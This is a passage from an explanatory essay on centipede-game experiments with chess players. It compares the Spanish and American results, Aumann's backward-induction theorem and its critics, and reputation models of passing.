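That calculation assumes the grandmasters chose independently, which may be wrong. Players talk between rounds at a tournament, and someone who had already taken part could have told others what happened. The Spanish data in Causal Methods include 17 grandmasters who moved first at Benasque, eight at Sestao and one at León, so a rumor at Benasque could have influenced most of them. But even counting only the eight at Sestao, the chance of a complete split from the 16 Americans is about one in 735,000.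 Gossip would also have had to encourage stopping at both main Spanish tournaments and passing at both American ones.

### What the players expected of their opponents

Palacios-Huerta and Volij thought that chess players stop because they expect each other to stop. The same reasoning could explain why a different group of chess players passed. Passing at node 1 means giving up a sure $4 for either $2 or $16. For someone who cares only about money, passing is the better choice unless the opponent has more than about an 86 percent chance of stopping at node 2.

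A modest difference in expectations could therefore produce a large difference in behavior. Players who all put the chance of a stop at 90 percent should all stop, while players who all put it at 80 percent should all pass.

The Americans were right to pass, since only 10 percent of their opponents stopped at node 2. It is less clear whether the Spanish players were right to stop. When a first player with one of the main titles passed, the opponent stopped in eight of 11 games, or 73 percent. That is below the threshold, but if the true rate were 86 percent, a sample of 11 would contain eight or fewer stops about one time in five.

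The players may have had different expectations because they had different information about their opponents. According to Levitt and colleagues, the Spanish players knew their opponents were chess players, while the Americans had to guess. This could matter because the chess players in the Spanish laboratory stopped less often when they faced students. But the Americans were in a tournament hotel full of chess players and had little reason to think anyone else was in the other room. The grandmaster who called his unseen opponent a friend seems to have assumed he was facing another chess player.

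Students in the Spanish laboratory stopped at node 1 in about 30 percent of their games against chess players. If the American players thought they were probably facing a chess player, and had the same expectations of chess players as the Spanish students, more than the observed 4 percent should have stopped there. The comparison is imperfect because the students had ten games to learn, but it suggests that the Americans probably expected a chess player to pass, in addition to having doubts about who their opponent was.

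Wang (2015), in *Belief and Higher-Order Belief in the Centipede Games*, objects that both teams assumed common knowledge of rationality among chess players, which no experiment can verify. Wang thinks experimenters should measure players' beliefs instead. The objection applies better to the Spanish study than to the American one, since Levitt and colleagues list doubts about the opponent among the reasons for passing.

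Wang had 120 students at the University of Pittsburgh play a three-node centipede game and forecast each other's choices. The pot grew in one version and stayed the same in the other, and Wang chose the payoffs so that the same forecasts would justify passing in both. When the pot grew, students were less likely to believe that their opponents would act in their own financial interest. They were also less likely to make the choice that would earn them the most if their forecasts were right. A growing pot seems to make opponents harder to predict, which would make it easier for two groups of chess players to form different expectations.

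Asking chess players in both countries for such forecasts would be a direct test of this explanation. Nobody appears to have done it.

### Recruitment, instructions and the other games

Levitt and colleagues let anyone in the tournaments take part but focused on recruiting highly ranked players. Most people played between rounds, after finishing a game early, or during a round they were sitting out. Some who were still competing for the top prizes asked to play after the tournament. These volunteers may differ from other chess players, but no one has tested this. However, the Americans passed much more often whether or not they had titles, so differences in recruitment could explain the disagreement only if they produced a large gap at every level of skill.

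The pairing of strong and weak players is an unlikely explanation. The first player chooses at node 1 before the opponent has moved, so the opponent's strength can matter only if the first player knows or guesses it. Most of the Spanish grandmasters faced players without titles. If the grandmasters knew this, the argument from beliefs suggests they should have passed more, because they had less reason to expect a perfectly rational opponent.

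The instructions may have differed in ways that mattered. Levitt and colleagues tried to follow the Spanish tournament procedure closely and told players they would play each game only once. They handed out written instructions and read aloud from a cue card. They called the first and second players White and Black, as in chess. If those labels had any effect, they probably reminded people of a contest, which should have encouraged stopping.

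Even a small change in procedure can complicate a replication. *Best practices in replication* (Chen, Chen and Riyanto, 2020) examines this problem in coordination games, where players do well only if their choices fit together. It focuses on common information, which players have when they all know that everyone has been told the same thing. The Americans learned that their opponents were getting the same instructions, so an obvious lack of common information is unlikely.

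A large change in presentation has made little difference to how students play. Rosemarie Nagel and Fang Fang Tang (1998) had students choose in advance when they would stop in a 12-node centipede game, instead of responding to each move. According to Iriberri and colleagues, the results were very similar to McKelvey and Palfrey's. If wording explains the gap between the chess studies, chess players must be far more sensitive to presentation than these students were.

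The other games in the American sessions can't account for the passing at node 1, because pairs that had not yet played them passed there too. It is less clear whether those games affected play at later nodes. According to the working paper, 77 percent of the pairs that began with the centipede game reached node 5, compared with about 45 percent of all pairs. If both figures are right, only about 12 percent of the pairs that began with Race to 100 got that far, which would mean that order had a large effect. But Levitt and colleagues report that order did not appear to affect play in the centipede game, so the 77 percent may be a misprint.

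### Country and chess customs

A general difference in trust between Spain and the United States is unlikely to explain the disagreement, because Spanish students who played the game once passed at node 1 about as readily as American students. If the country matters, it is probably because of something particular to its chess players or tournaments. Each team worked in only one country, so no one has separated the effect of the country from that of the experimenters' procedures.

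Levitt and colleagues suggest that their players cooperated because cooperative arrangements, such as agreed draws, are common in tournament chess. A draw gives each player half a point, and near the end of a tournament it may secure a good result for both, so players sometimes agree to draw before the game starts. Like players who keep passing in the centipede game, they both gain by not trying to beat each other.

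Chess players also report agreeing to split their prize money, with 60 percent going to the winner of their game and 40 percent to the loser. If $1,000 depends on the result, the winner gets $600 and the loser $400, instead of the winner getting it all. Evenly matched players average $500 either way, but the deal removes most of the risk.

Such customs plausibly affect how chess players see an unfamiliar game. In *Strategy and Sociability* (2014), an article about chess as a social activity, Gary Alan Fine argues that thinking grows out of cultural context as well as individual experience. The grandmaster who passed because he could trust his "friend" may have seen the experiment as another chance for chess players to help each other.

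This explanation has several problems. The evidence for the customs is anecdotal. Players who split a prize can talk beforehand and may meet again, while the players in the experiment were anonymous and could not make promises. Splitting a prize is also a form of insurance, so even a completely selfish player might want it. The American chess players stopped at about the same rates as McKelvey and Palfrey's students, who presumably had no such customs, so the chess players' passing may not need a special explanation.

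The customs may explain why the Americans passed, but they would explain why the Spanish players stopped only if they were much weaker in Spain or less relevant to the way the Spanish experiment was run. Nobody has compared the customs in the two countries, and Levitt and colleagues offer them only as a possible reason for the cooperation in their own experiment.

### The dispute over minimax play

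The dispute over minimax play also concerns whether professionals carry their skills into the laboratory, but in games where trust has no role. In a soccer penalty kick, the kicker chooses where to aim and the goalkeeper chooses which way to dive. A kicker who always aims left is easy to stop, so minimax play means aiming at random, in proportions that leave the goalkeeper no better off diving one way than the other. Each choice must also be independent of earlier ones, because a goalkeeper could exploit any pattern.

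In a 2008 paper, Palacios-Huerta and Volij had professional soccer players and students play a laboratory game with the same structure as a situation the professionals face on the field. The professionals came very close to equilibrium, and their successive choices were independent. The students did much worse. Palacios-Huerta and Volij found the same difference in a second game, which the professionals had never encountered, and concluded that skill and experience had transferred to the laboratory.

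Levitt, List and the economist David Reiley tested the claim with other groups in *What Happens in the Field Stays in the Field* (2010). They recruited American professional soccer players, world-class poker players, professional bridge players and students, and none of these groups came close to minimax play. They also had professionals play against preprogrammed computers, and concluded that the players most likely could not transfer their skill at randomizing to an unfamiliar setting. FORRT's atlas lists this study as the failed replication, though its professionals were not the ones in the original experiment.

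In *Does Experience Teach?*, Wooders (2010) instead reanalyzed the original data. Professionals who used an action more than the theory implies in the first half of the experiment tended to use it less than the theory implies in the second half, so their overall averages could look right even though their play was changing. The averages also varied less from one professional to the next than random play would produce. If many people each toss a fair coin 100 times, they won't nearly all get 50 heads. On each of these measures, the students were closer to minimax play than the professionals were.

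A direct published reply from Palacios-Huerta and Volij to either paper is hard to find. *The Beautiful Dataset* (Palacios-Huerta, 2025) defends using sports to test economic theories. Palacios-Huerta argues that sports can combine the advantages of laboratory and field data, and that economists' reluctance to recognize this has slowed research. Wooders and Levitt's team could accept that sports data are valuable and still doubt that soccer players bring minimax play into the laboratory.

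The minimax dispute involves different people and a different kind of game, so we can't use it to judge which chess result is more typical. But it is a reason not to assume that someone who excels at a game will apply the same skill to an experimenter's version of it.

### How chess players choose a move

In most chess positions, players can't use backward induction because the end of the game is too distant to reason back from. Instead, they examine a few promising moves, look some way ahead, and judge whether the resulting position is good.

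The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess players to think aloud as they chose a move. Grandmasters found better moves than weaker players, but they did not examine many more possibilities or look much further ahead. They seemed to see quickly which moves deserved attention. In 1973 the psychologists William Chase and Herbert Simon showed players positions for a few seconds and asked them to reconstruct the board. Strong players did much better than weak ones with positions from real games, because they recognized familiar patterns, but had little or no advantage when the pieces were placed at random.

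Later researchers have given more weight to calculation, and there is evidence that stronger players search more deeply. Pattern recognition seems especially important for beginners. PsyPost's *Pattern recognition drives early chess skill development* describes a study that linked learners' early progress in chess to pattern recognition. The study tested learners on 40 chess positions, half from strong players' games and half random, and on a puzzle that involves planning a series of moves with stacked discs.

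If chess skill depends partly on familiar patterns, it may not help much in a new game. Levitt and colleagues cite de Groot's finding that chess players have trouble applying their skills in unfamiliar settings, even fairly similar ones. They saw a similar problem in Race to 100, where many players who solved the version with round key numbers failed to solve the other version.

Chess players also make mistakes in positions where backward induction gives a definite answer. In *Complexity and Choice*, Salant and Spenkuch (2022) studied about 227 million endgame moves on the chess website Lichess, made by nearly a quarter of a million experienced players. Computers have solved every endgame with up to six pieces, so the researchers knew whether each available move would win, draw or lose against perfect play. For winning moves, they also knew how long it would take to force checkmate if the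 opponent held out as long as possible.

Players were less likely to choose a winning move when the path to checkmate was longer. When the path grew by two nodes, one for each player, the chance that they chose a particular winning move fell by 10 to 24 percent. Overall, the study's figures imply that players chose a drawing or losing move only about 6 percent of the time when they could have won.

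The data included about 3.4 million moves by players with chess titles, nearly 350,000 of them by grandmasters. Titled players were much more accurate than others only when the quickest win took many moves. Both groups made fewer mistakes when they had more time, but titled players improved more. Chess skill therefore includes the ability to handle longer solutions, though this ability has limits and takes time to use.

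Salant and Spenkuch explain the errors with a model of satisficing, in which a player judges moves one at a time in random order and makes the first that seems good enough. These judgments are accurate when the path ahead is simple enough for the player's skill, and become less reliable as the path gets longer.

The model fits a pattern in the data. When a position offered two winning moves, players more often chose the one with the shorter path to checkmate. Salant and Spenkuch prove that players would not favor the shorter path if they judged every move with some error and then chose the one that looked best. Their errors would be larger for the longer path, so they would sometimes overrate it enough to choose it.

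The centipede game has only six nodes, with two choices at each, and nothing here suggests that a grandmaster would find it hard to solve. But the chess evidence makes "second nature" a poor description of backward induction. Chess players look ahead selectively and often settle for a move that seems good enough, so a grandmaster may not automatically start at node 6 and work back.

### Chess and Go players in other games

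In *Chess Players' Performance Beyond 64 Squares* (2010), Christoph Bühren and Björn Frank reported little sign of special reasoning in a number-guessing contest they ran with more than 6,000 chess players, from amateurs to world-class professionals. In the usual form of this contest, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average. If you expect an average of 50, you should pick about 33. If you expect everyone else to work that out, you should pick about 22. If rationality is common knowledge, this reasoning leads to zero.

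Grandmasters guessed much like other people, even when they competed only against players of about their own strength. They may still have reasoned well, because zero is a losing guess if other people choose higher numbers. But if grandmasters took each other's rationality for granted, as Palacios-Huerta and Volij suggest, their guesses should have been much closer to zero than other people's.

Among the Go professionals Baghestanian and Frey tested, a high ranking and skill at logic puzzles had opposite relationships with cooperation. If the same is true of chess, players with high titles might stop early for reasons that have little to do with skill at logic.

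One possible reason is that chess players learn to expect the opponent's most damaging reply. This makes sense in chess, where whatever helps one player hurts the other. A person who thought this way at node 1 would compare the $4 from stopping with the $2 they would get if they passed and the opponent stopped, and would take the $4 without thinking about node 6. Someone who disliked unequal payoffs might also stop at node 1, because the $3 difference there is the smallest in the game. The Spanish grandmasters' choices are consistent with either motive, as well as with backward induction. But if chess had taught them to expect the worst from an opponent, it should have taught the American grandmasters the same thing, and none of them stopped at node 1.

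## Does rationality require stopping at the first node?

Rationality requires stopping at the first node only if the players also hold certain beliefs about each other. Theorists have argued since the 1980s about whether anyone could keep those beliefs after seeing an opponent pass. All 16 American grandmasters who moved first passed, then, but they didn't necessarily make a mistake. The most important theorem in favor of stopping is Robert Aumann's.

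### Aumann's theorem

In *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995), Aumann proved that common knowledge of rationality leads players to the backward-induction outcome in any game of perfect information without tied payoffs. In a game of perfect information, players move one at a time and see every earlier move. Ties matter because if stopping and passing at the last node gave the last player the same payoff, both would be rational, and the previous player couldn't predict which the opponent would choose.

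Aumann defined "know" and "rational" precisely. A player can know only what is true. *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022) explains that theorists model this by listing the possible states of the world and grouping together those that a player can't tell apart. The player knows whatever holds in every state of the group. A player is rational at a node unless they know of another plan that would pay them more from that node on. In *On the Centipede Game* (1998), Aumann notes that the theorem requires rationality at every node, even one that the player knows the game won't reach. He calls this substantive rationality.

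A short version of the chess studies' game, cut off after node 3, is enough to show how the proof works.

| Game ends at | First player gets | Second player gets |
|---|---|---|
| Node 1 | $4 | $1 |
| Node 2 | $2 | $8 |
| Node 3 | $16 | $4 |
| Nobody stops | $8 | $32 |

At node 3 the first player gets $16 by stopping and $8 by passing, so a rational first player plans to stop there. The second player knows that the first player is rational, and so knows that passing at node 2 would pay $4, while stopping would pay $8. The second player therefore plans to stop at node 2. The first player knows that the second player is rational and has worked out what would happen at node 3. The first player therefore knows that passing at node 1 would pay only $2, and stops for $4.

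The players have all this knowledge before anyone moves. The second player uses it to plan for node 2, but will have to choose there only if the first player continues at node 1, which the second player knew would not happen.

### What an unexpected pass could mean

In the late 1980s, Ken Binmore, Philip Reny, Cristina Bicchieri, and Philip Pettit and Robert Sugden criticized backward induction on these grounds. According to *Backward induction in games*, a later attempt to reconstruct the argument in formal logic, these critics considered the assumptions needed to defend it implausible or even incoherent. In *King of the Hill*, Dufwenberg and Van Essen (2016) trace the objection to Reny and the economist Kaushik Basu in the mid-1980s, and find most of it already in a 1957 book by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa.

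Suppose the first player passes at node 1. If common knowledge of rationality implies stopping there, then rationality was not common knowledge. The second player must predict what the first player will do at node 3 without assuming that it was. Yet backward induction uses that assumption to show that the second player would stop at node 2, which was the first player's reason for stopping at node 1.

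Reny (1995), in *Rational Behaviour in Extensive-Form Games*, proved for one such game that rationality can't remain a common belief at every point the game could reach. He argued that a player can therefore rationally depart from backward induction even if everyone starts out believing that everyone is rational. Pettit and Sugden discussed the same problem in the prisoner's dilemma repeated for a fixed number of rounds. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or betray each other, and backward induction again leads them to betray each other from the start.

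Ben-Porath (1992), in *Rationality, Nash Equilibrium and Backward Induction in Perfect Information Games*, uses a four-node game to describe three theories the second player might form after seeing the first player pass. With the chess studies' payoffs, the second player could stop at node 4 and get $32, leaving the first player $8, or pass and get $16, while the first player gets $64.

One theory is that the first player is irrational and chooses at random. If the second player then passes at node 2, they have an even chance of getting $4 or $32. That averages $18, which is more than the $8 they would get by stopping.

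Another possibility is that the first player is rational but thinks the second player chooses at random. A first player who thought this would pass again at node 3, since an even chance of $8 or $64 is worth more on average than $16. The second player should therefore pass at node 2 and collect $32 at node 4.

Finally, the first player may be rational and believe that the second player is too, but expect the second player to mistake a pass at node 1 for irrationality and so pass at node 2. The first player plans to take $16 at node 3. A second player who suspects this should stop at node 2.

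A single pass is consistent with all three theories, and the second player's best reply depends on which is true. If the first player thinks there is more than a one-in-seven chance that the second player will believe either of the first two, passing at node 1 and stopping at node 3 has a higher expected payoff than stopping at node 1. So someone can understand backward induction, believe that the opponent understands it, and still have a good reason to pass.

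The second player can't resolve the difficulty by reasoning further. If a rational player may pass to set a trap, a pass isn't a sign of irrationality, and the second player should suspect one and stop. But if second players always stopped, the trap would never work, and a pass would again look irrational.

### Aumann's replies

Aumann considered the objection unsound. In his theorem, common knowledge refers to the start of play. If the first player passes, the theorem's condition was not met, so the theorem makes no prediction about what happens next. But Binmore's claim was about that case. He held that rational players would not necessarily return to the backward-induction path after a departure from it, and in *Rationality and Backward Induction* he believed that theorists had come to accept this.

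In 1998 Aumann gave a second reply, a new proof for the centipede game that assumes rationality only at the nodes players reach. He called this weaker condition material rationality. In the proof, he considers the last node that players could reach if material rationality were common knowledge.

Suppose the players could reach node 3 in the three-node game. The first player would stop there, and the second player would know this at node 2. The second player would then have passed at node 2 knowing that this would bring $4 instead of $8, which is irrational, so they can't reach node 3. Now suppose node 2 is the last node they could reach. The second player would stop there, and the first player would have passed at node 1 knowing that this would bring $2 instead of $4. That is also irrational, so the game ends at node 1. The same argument works for a centipede game of any length.

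The result depends on judging each choice by what the player knows when making it. Aumann shows this with an example where the players are judged only by what they knew before play began. The second player can't initially tell two situations apart. In the first, the first player passes at node 1 and will stop at node 3. In the second, the first player stops at node 1 but would have passed at node 3. The second player doesn't know that planning to pass at node 2 is a mistake, because passing would be better in the second situation if play got that far. Both players therefore count as rational even in the first situation, where both pass. But a second player who reaches node 2 knows it is the first situation, and should stop.

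The 1998 proof answers the complaint that Aumann relied on what players would do at nodes they never reach. It still assumes that a second player who reaches node 2 knows everything they knew at the start. This is trivial if they really had knowledge, because nothing that happens can contradict what is true. Aumann warns that the proof requires this kind of absolute certainty, and that believing something with probability 1 is not enough. But people at a chess tournament have only beliefs about each other, which can turn out to be wrong however confident they are.

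### How players revise their beliefs

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker argued that common knowledge of substantive rationality does not guarantee the backward-induction outcome, which appeared to contradict Aumann's theorem. A 1998 conference held a two-and-a-half-hour round table on the issue. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern showed that Stalnaker and Aumann interpreted the same condition differently.

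Backward induction can lead both players to pass at every node. Suppose the players get $2 each if the game ends at node 1, $1 each if it ends at node 2, nothing if it ends at node 3, and $3 each if nobody stops. At node 3 the first player should pass, since $3 is better than nothing. Both players should therefore pass at the earlier nodes too, since $3 is also more than they would get by stopping there.

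Now suppose the second player would see a pass at node 1 as a sign of confusion and expect the first player to foolishly stop at node 3. The second player would then stop at node 2 to save the $1. If the first player knows this, they will stop at node 1 and take $2. Neither player is surprised, and everything they actually believe is true, but they do not reach the backward-induction outcome.

On Aumann's interpretation, the second player is not rational at node 2. They know at the start that the first player plans to pass at node 3, so stopping at node 2 would give up $2. Stalnaker's interpretation counts the second player as rational, because it judges them by what they would believe on reaching node 2, and by then they would have changed their mind about the first player.

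In *Substantive Rationality and Backward Induction*, Halpern (2016) built a model in which both results are true under the appropriate assumptions. The disagreement is therefore about what players would believe after a surprise. Rationality doesn't settle that, because it requires people to choose well given their beliefs, and several beliefs may be reasonable after something they had thought impossible happens.

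### Which outcomes are possible under weaker assumptions?

Ben-Porath replaced common knowledge of rationality with common certainty of it. A player is certain of something if they give it a probability of 1, even if it is false. Common certainty of rationality means that every player is certain that all players are rational, certain that every player is certain of this, and so on without end. Ben-Porath assumed this only at the start of the game and did not restrict what players might believe if an opponent surprised them.

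He proved that the possible outcomes are those left after a process of elimination. The process first removes any plan that never does better than some alternative and sometimes does worse. It then repeatedly removes any plan that does worse than some alternative, or a random mixture of alternatives, against every plan the opponent has left.

In the three-node game, the first step removes the first player's plan to pass at both node 1 and node 3. That plan does worse than stopping at node 3 if the second player passes, and just as well if the second player stops. The process then ends without removing the second player's plan to pass at node 2, because that plan does as well as stopping there if the first player stops at node 1. The game can therefore end at node 1, 2 or 3. In the chess studies' six-node game, the same method rules out passing at nodes 5 and 6 but allows the game to end at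 any of the first five nodes.

Ben-Porath also found that the first player passes only if they think the second player may have given a pass a probability of exactly zero. If the second player had thought a pass even slightly possible, they would already have had an explanation for it in which the first player was rational, and would have remained certain that the first player was rational. If there is also common certainty that nobody gives zero probability to what is actually true, the first player stops at node 1 however long the game is.

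Occasional mistakes can also restore backward induction. Suppose everyone is certain that players reason correctly but sometimes make the wrong move by accident, everyone is certain that everyone is certain of this, and so on. The second player can then dismiss a pass as a slip and expect the first player to stop at the next opportunity. Ben-Porath proved that the players will plan to stop at every node if such slips are rare enough. With the chess studies' payoffs, "rare enough" means less than about one choice in seven.

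Mistakes in Rosenthal's model have the opposite effect because they become more common when less is at stake. In Ben-Porath's model, mistakes stay rare at every node, and players can explain an unexpected move as a harmless mistake.

Battigalli and Siniscalchi (2002), in *Strong Belief and Forward Induction Reasoning*, obtained early stopping in another way, by assuming that players credit their opponent with the most sophisticated reasoning the evidence allows. A player strongly believes something if they believe it from the start until the evidence contradicts it. After a surprise, the player abandons only the most demanding assumptions about the opponent.

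In a four-node centipede game, a first player who reasons all the way back from node 4 stops at node 1. If the first player passes, the second player must conclude that the first player did not reason all the way back. But the first player may still be rational and believe that the second player is rational, and would then stop at node 3. The second player therefore stops at node 2, and the first player gains nothing by passing.

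Battigalli and Siniscalchi proved that if this kind of belief is common among the players, they reach the backward-induction outcome in every game of perfect information without ties. But the two researchers acknowledge that the result requires "rather strong assumptions" about how people revise their beliefs. A second player who sees a pass and immediately concludes that the opponent is irrational breaks no rule of rational choice.

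Players who revise their beliefs in this way may also stop at node 1 without using backward induction. In a four-node game of Reny's, the first player can get 3 units by stopping at node 1 but only 2 by stopping at node 3. If the first player passes at node 1, the second player can infer that the first player doesn't plan to stop at node 3 and must be hoping for the 4 units available if nobody stops. The second player's best reply is to pass at node 2 and stop at node 4, which leaves the first player with nothing. Under backward induction, the second player would expect a stop at node 3 and so would stop at node 2. The first player stops at node 1 in both cases, expecting the second player to stop at node 4 in the first case and at node 2 in the second.

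The table applies these results to the six-node game, assuming that both players care only about their own money.

| Assumption at the start of play | Where the game can end |
|---|---|
| Both players are rational | Any of nodes 1 to 6 |
| Common certainty of rationality | Any of nodes 1 to 5 |
| Common certainty of rationality, and that nobody gives zero probability to the truth | Node 1 |
| Common certainty of rationality, and that rare slips are possible at every node | Node 1, unless someone slips |
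| Common strong belief in rationality | Node 1 |
| Common knowledge of rationality | Node 1 |

### A game where each player moves only once

The objection to backward induction applies when a player who has done something unexpected will move again. If each player moves only once, nobody needs to predict the later choices of someone who has just departed from the theory. In *The logic of backward induction*, Arieli and Aumann (2015) call such games simple and prove that common strong belief in rationality leads to the backward-induction outcome in them. Dufwenberg and Van Essen quote them as writing that backward-induction reasoning "applies only to simple games."

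Dufwenberg and Van Essen used a game of this kind to give backward induction what they called its best shot. The game is based on an old puzzle about a line of hungry lions and a sleeping lamb. The first lion may eat the lamb, but a lion that eats falls asleep and becomes a lamb, which the next lion may eat. Each lion would most like to eat and survive, but would rather go hungry than be eaten.

In the experiment, the lions became subjects who could charge a hill and become king. In the main version, the line game, players take turns. A player who charges becomes king and dethrones any previous king, and the next player then chooses. The game ends if a player stays idle. At the end, the king gets $8, dethroned kings get nothing, and everyone else gets $4.

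The last player in line should charge, because nobody is left to dethrone them. The player before should stay idle, because the last player would dethrone them if they charged. The player before that can therefore charge safely, and the pattern alternates back to the front of the line. The first player should charge if the number of players is odd and stay idle if it is even.

In a second version, the ring game, everyone who has not yet been king decides at the same time in each round whether to charge, and one of those who charge becomes king at random. The backward-induction solution is the same, but charging early is riskier because more people could dethrone the king. With three players, charging first in the line game pays if the next player has at least an even chance of staying idle. In the ring game, it pays only if each of the other two players has at least a 77 percent chance of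 following the theory.

The participants were 164 undergraduates at the University of Alabama. Each wrote down what they would do in every position or round before learning which role they would have. Some played a two-player game first, while others started with a three- or four-player game. The table shows how many gave the complete backward-induction plan.

| Players in the game | Line game, no earlier game | Line game, after a two-player game | Ring game, no earlier game | Ring game, after a two-player game |
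|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87% | – | 79% | – |
| 3 | 24% | 59% | 4% | 42% |
| 4 | 19% | 43% | 0% | 17% |

Most students solved the two-player game, but few solved a longer game without playing the two-player game first. A student who chose at random would give the correct plan for three players one time in eight, so 24 percent is only a little better than guessing. Playing the two-player game first helped, especially before a three-player game. The percentages for the two-player games come from 38 and 42 students, and each of the others comes from only 17 to 24.

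The objection about belief revision can't explain these failures, because a player who does something unexpected in the line game never moves again. Ordinary people therefore depart from backward induction even where its theoretical basis is strongest. That makes it less likely that students pass in the centipede game because of subtle doubts about how an opponent would interpret a pass, though such doubts may still matter to some people.

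Doubts about other players, and kindness, can still affect choices in the line game. Of the 21 students who played the three-player line game without practice, nine planned to stay idle in the first two positions and charge only in the last. This plan guarantees that they will never be dethroned, and it makes sense for someone who doesn't trust the next player to see the danger of charging. But at least 19 of the 21 would have stayed idle in second position, so charging first would have earned more than $7 on average instead of $4.

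Another five students planned never to charge, even in last position, where charging would have earned them $8 instead of $4 at no risk. They may have misunderstood the game or not wanted to take $8 from the sitting king.

Small stakes probably don't fully explain such failures. In *High-Stakes Failures of Backward Induction* (2022), Klein Teeselink, van Dolder and colleagues examined more than 40 years of data from the American television show *The Price Is Right*, where contestants play in turn for valuable prizes and backward induction also gives the best strategy.

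### What can a choice at node 1 reveal?

When a player passes at node 1 to earn more money, we can infer only that they thought the opponent was likely enough to pass too. They may think the opponent can't do backward induction, or that an opponent who can will misread the first pass. We can't tell from the pass whether the player can do backward induction.

Stopping at node 1 doesn't show how a player reasoned either. In Reny's game, players can reach the backward-induction outcome by careful reasoning that doesn't use backward induction.

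By the standards of these theorems, the American chess players did not behave very irrationally. A player stopped in 95 of their 102 games, and two rational players who care only about money could have produced any of those endings. In 83 games a player stopped by node 5, which is possible even if rationality was common certainty at the start. Only the seven games in which nobody stopped need another explanation.

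This is weak evidence that the Americans were rational, because the theory allows almost any ending when players can hold any beliefs about each other.

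## When does a sophisticated player gain by passing?

With the chess studies' payoffs, a player who cares only about money gains by passing if the chance that the opponent stops next is below six in seven, or about 86 percent. The American chess players stopped much less often than that at every node, so passing was the profitable choice against them. An opponent might pass out of generosity, to seem generous, by mistake, or in the hope of stopping just before the other player does. In the broadest comparison of these explanations, generosity mattered least.

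### The break-even stopping probability

Let q be the chance that the opponent stops at node 2. Passing at node 1 and stopping at node 3 pays 2q + 16(1 − q) dollars on average. This is more than the $4 from stopping at node 1 if q is below 6/7, the break-even stopping probability.

At each of the first five nodes, a player gains on average by passing if the probability q that the opponent stops next is below 6/7. If stopping pays x, passing pays x/2 when the opponent stops next and 4x when the opponent passes. The average payoff from passing, qx/2 + 4x(1 − q), equals x when q is 6/7. The threshold is the same at all five nodes because all the payoffs grow in proportion.

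The calculation can understate the case for passing, since a player who reaches node 3 may do even better by passing again. If the first player thinks that anyone who passes at node 2 will also pass at node 4, getting past node 2 is worth $64, and the break-even rises to about 97 percent. Risk aversion lowers the break-even, to two-thirds for someone who minds losing half their money as much as they enjoy doubling it.

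In one game used by Hu and colleagues, the pot doubles with each pass, but the larger share is only 2.5 times the smaller one, instead of four times. If a player passes and the opponent then stops, the player gets a fifth less than by stopping first, rather than half less. Passing therefore pays unless the opponent is at least about 94 percent likely to stop.

### What passing earned in the two chess studies

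In the American games, a first player who passed at node 1 and planned to stop at node 3 could expect to earn about 3.6 times as much as one who stopped at once. At node 5, passing was worth about 1.8 times as much as stopping.

The Spanish results are much closer to break-even. The 11 International and Federation Masters who passed at node 1 averaged $5.82, but if two of the three opponents who passed had stopped instead, the average would have been $3.27, less than the $4 for stopping. Eight stops in 11 games are consistent with a true stopping rate between 39 and 94 percent, so we can't tell from these games whether passing had a higher expected payoff than stopping.

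The other 54 or 55 first players who passed would provide a better test. Causal Methods tabulates where the games ended only for players with main titles, and leaves the rest as an exercise for students. But if as few as seven of these other players got past node 2 and took $16, the first players who passed would have come out ahead as a group. If the grandmasters' opponents would also have stopped 73 percent of the time, stopping at node 1 cost each grandmaster less than $2 on average.

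### Why selfish players might imitate generous ones

A selfish player may pass to seem like someone who will keep passing. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, worked out how this kind of pretence could sustain cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma repeated for a known number of rounds, where backward induction leads the players to betray each other from the start.

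Suppose one player thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the other can only play tit-for-tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying the opponent's previous move. In each round, the players each get 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both betray. If only one betrays, the betrayer gets 1.5 and the cooperator loses 1.

A selfish player who departs from tit-for-tat reveals that they are selfish. Backward induction then applies, and both players get 0 in every remaining round, so a betrayal earns at most 1.5 in total. Playing tit-for-tat keeps the opponent unsure whether the player is selfish and gives the opponent a reason to cooperate, which is worth more when many rounds remain. With these numbers, the formula of Kreps and colleagues implies that a selfish player will imitate tit-for-tat as long as more than 72 rounds are left, whether the game lasts 100 rounds or 10,000.

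The true figure may be much lower, as Kreps and colleagues acknowledge. Their method would rule out betrayal only before the last ten rounds if the player were certain of facing tit-for-tat, even though betrayal would then make sense only in the last round.

Cooperation can survive even when both players know that neither is committed to tit-for-tat, as long as their selfishness isn't common knowledge. Suppose one player might have been committed but isn't, and is unsure whether the opponent knows this. That player will keep acting committed, and the opponent will pretend to believe it because cooperation benefits them too.

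But not every doubt has this effect. Kreps and colleagues also considered players who might enjoy mutual cooperation. If only one player might be of this type, the two still betray each other throughout. If both might be, cooperation is possible but not guaranteed. Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the reputation model in an experiment and found that it predicted play well.

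### A numerical example with a few generous players

McKelvey and Palfrey applied the same idea to the centipede game by assuming that 5 percent of players always pass. For simplicity, suppose the rest care only about money and never make mistakes. If every selfish second player stopped at node 2, a first player who always passed would get $2 from 95 percent of opponents and $256 from the others. That averages $14.70, so always passing would earn more than stopping at node 1 for $4.

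The table shows the equilibrium for the chess studies' payoffs.

| Node | Selfish players who stop | All players who stop | Share of games ending here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 68% | 65% | 65% |
| 5 | 90% | 86% | 30% |
| 6 | 100% | 86% | 4% |
| Nobody stops | – | – | 1% |

Selfish second players have to stop at node 4 some of the time and pass the rest. If they all stopped there, anyone who passed would be generous, so the first player would pass at node 5. A selfish second player would then do better by passing at node 4 and stopping at node 6. But if they all passed at node 4, only 5 percent of the second players at node 6 would be generous, so a selfish first player would stop at node 5. A selfish second player would then do better by stopping at node 4.

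Play is in balance when 65 percent of second players stop at node 4. Of every 100, 35 then remain, and five of those are generous. A selfish first player at node 5 therefore has a one in seven chance of meeting a pass, which makes her indifferent between stopping and passing.

Selfish first players average $27.60 in this equilibrium and selfish second players $32, compared with $4 and $1 when everyone stops immediately. Even with fewer generous players, every selfish first player would still pass at node 1 in equilibrium, as long as more than one player in 343 was generous.

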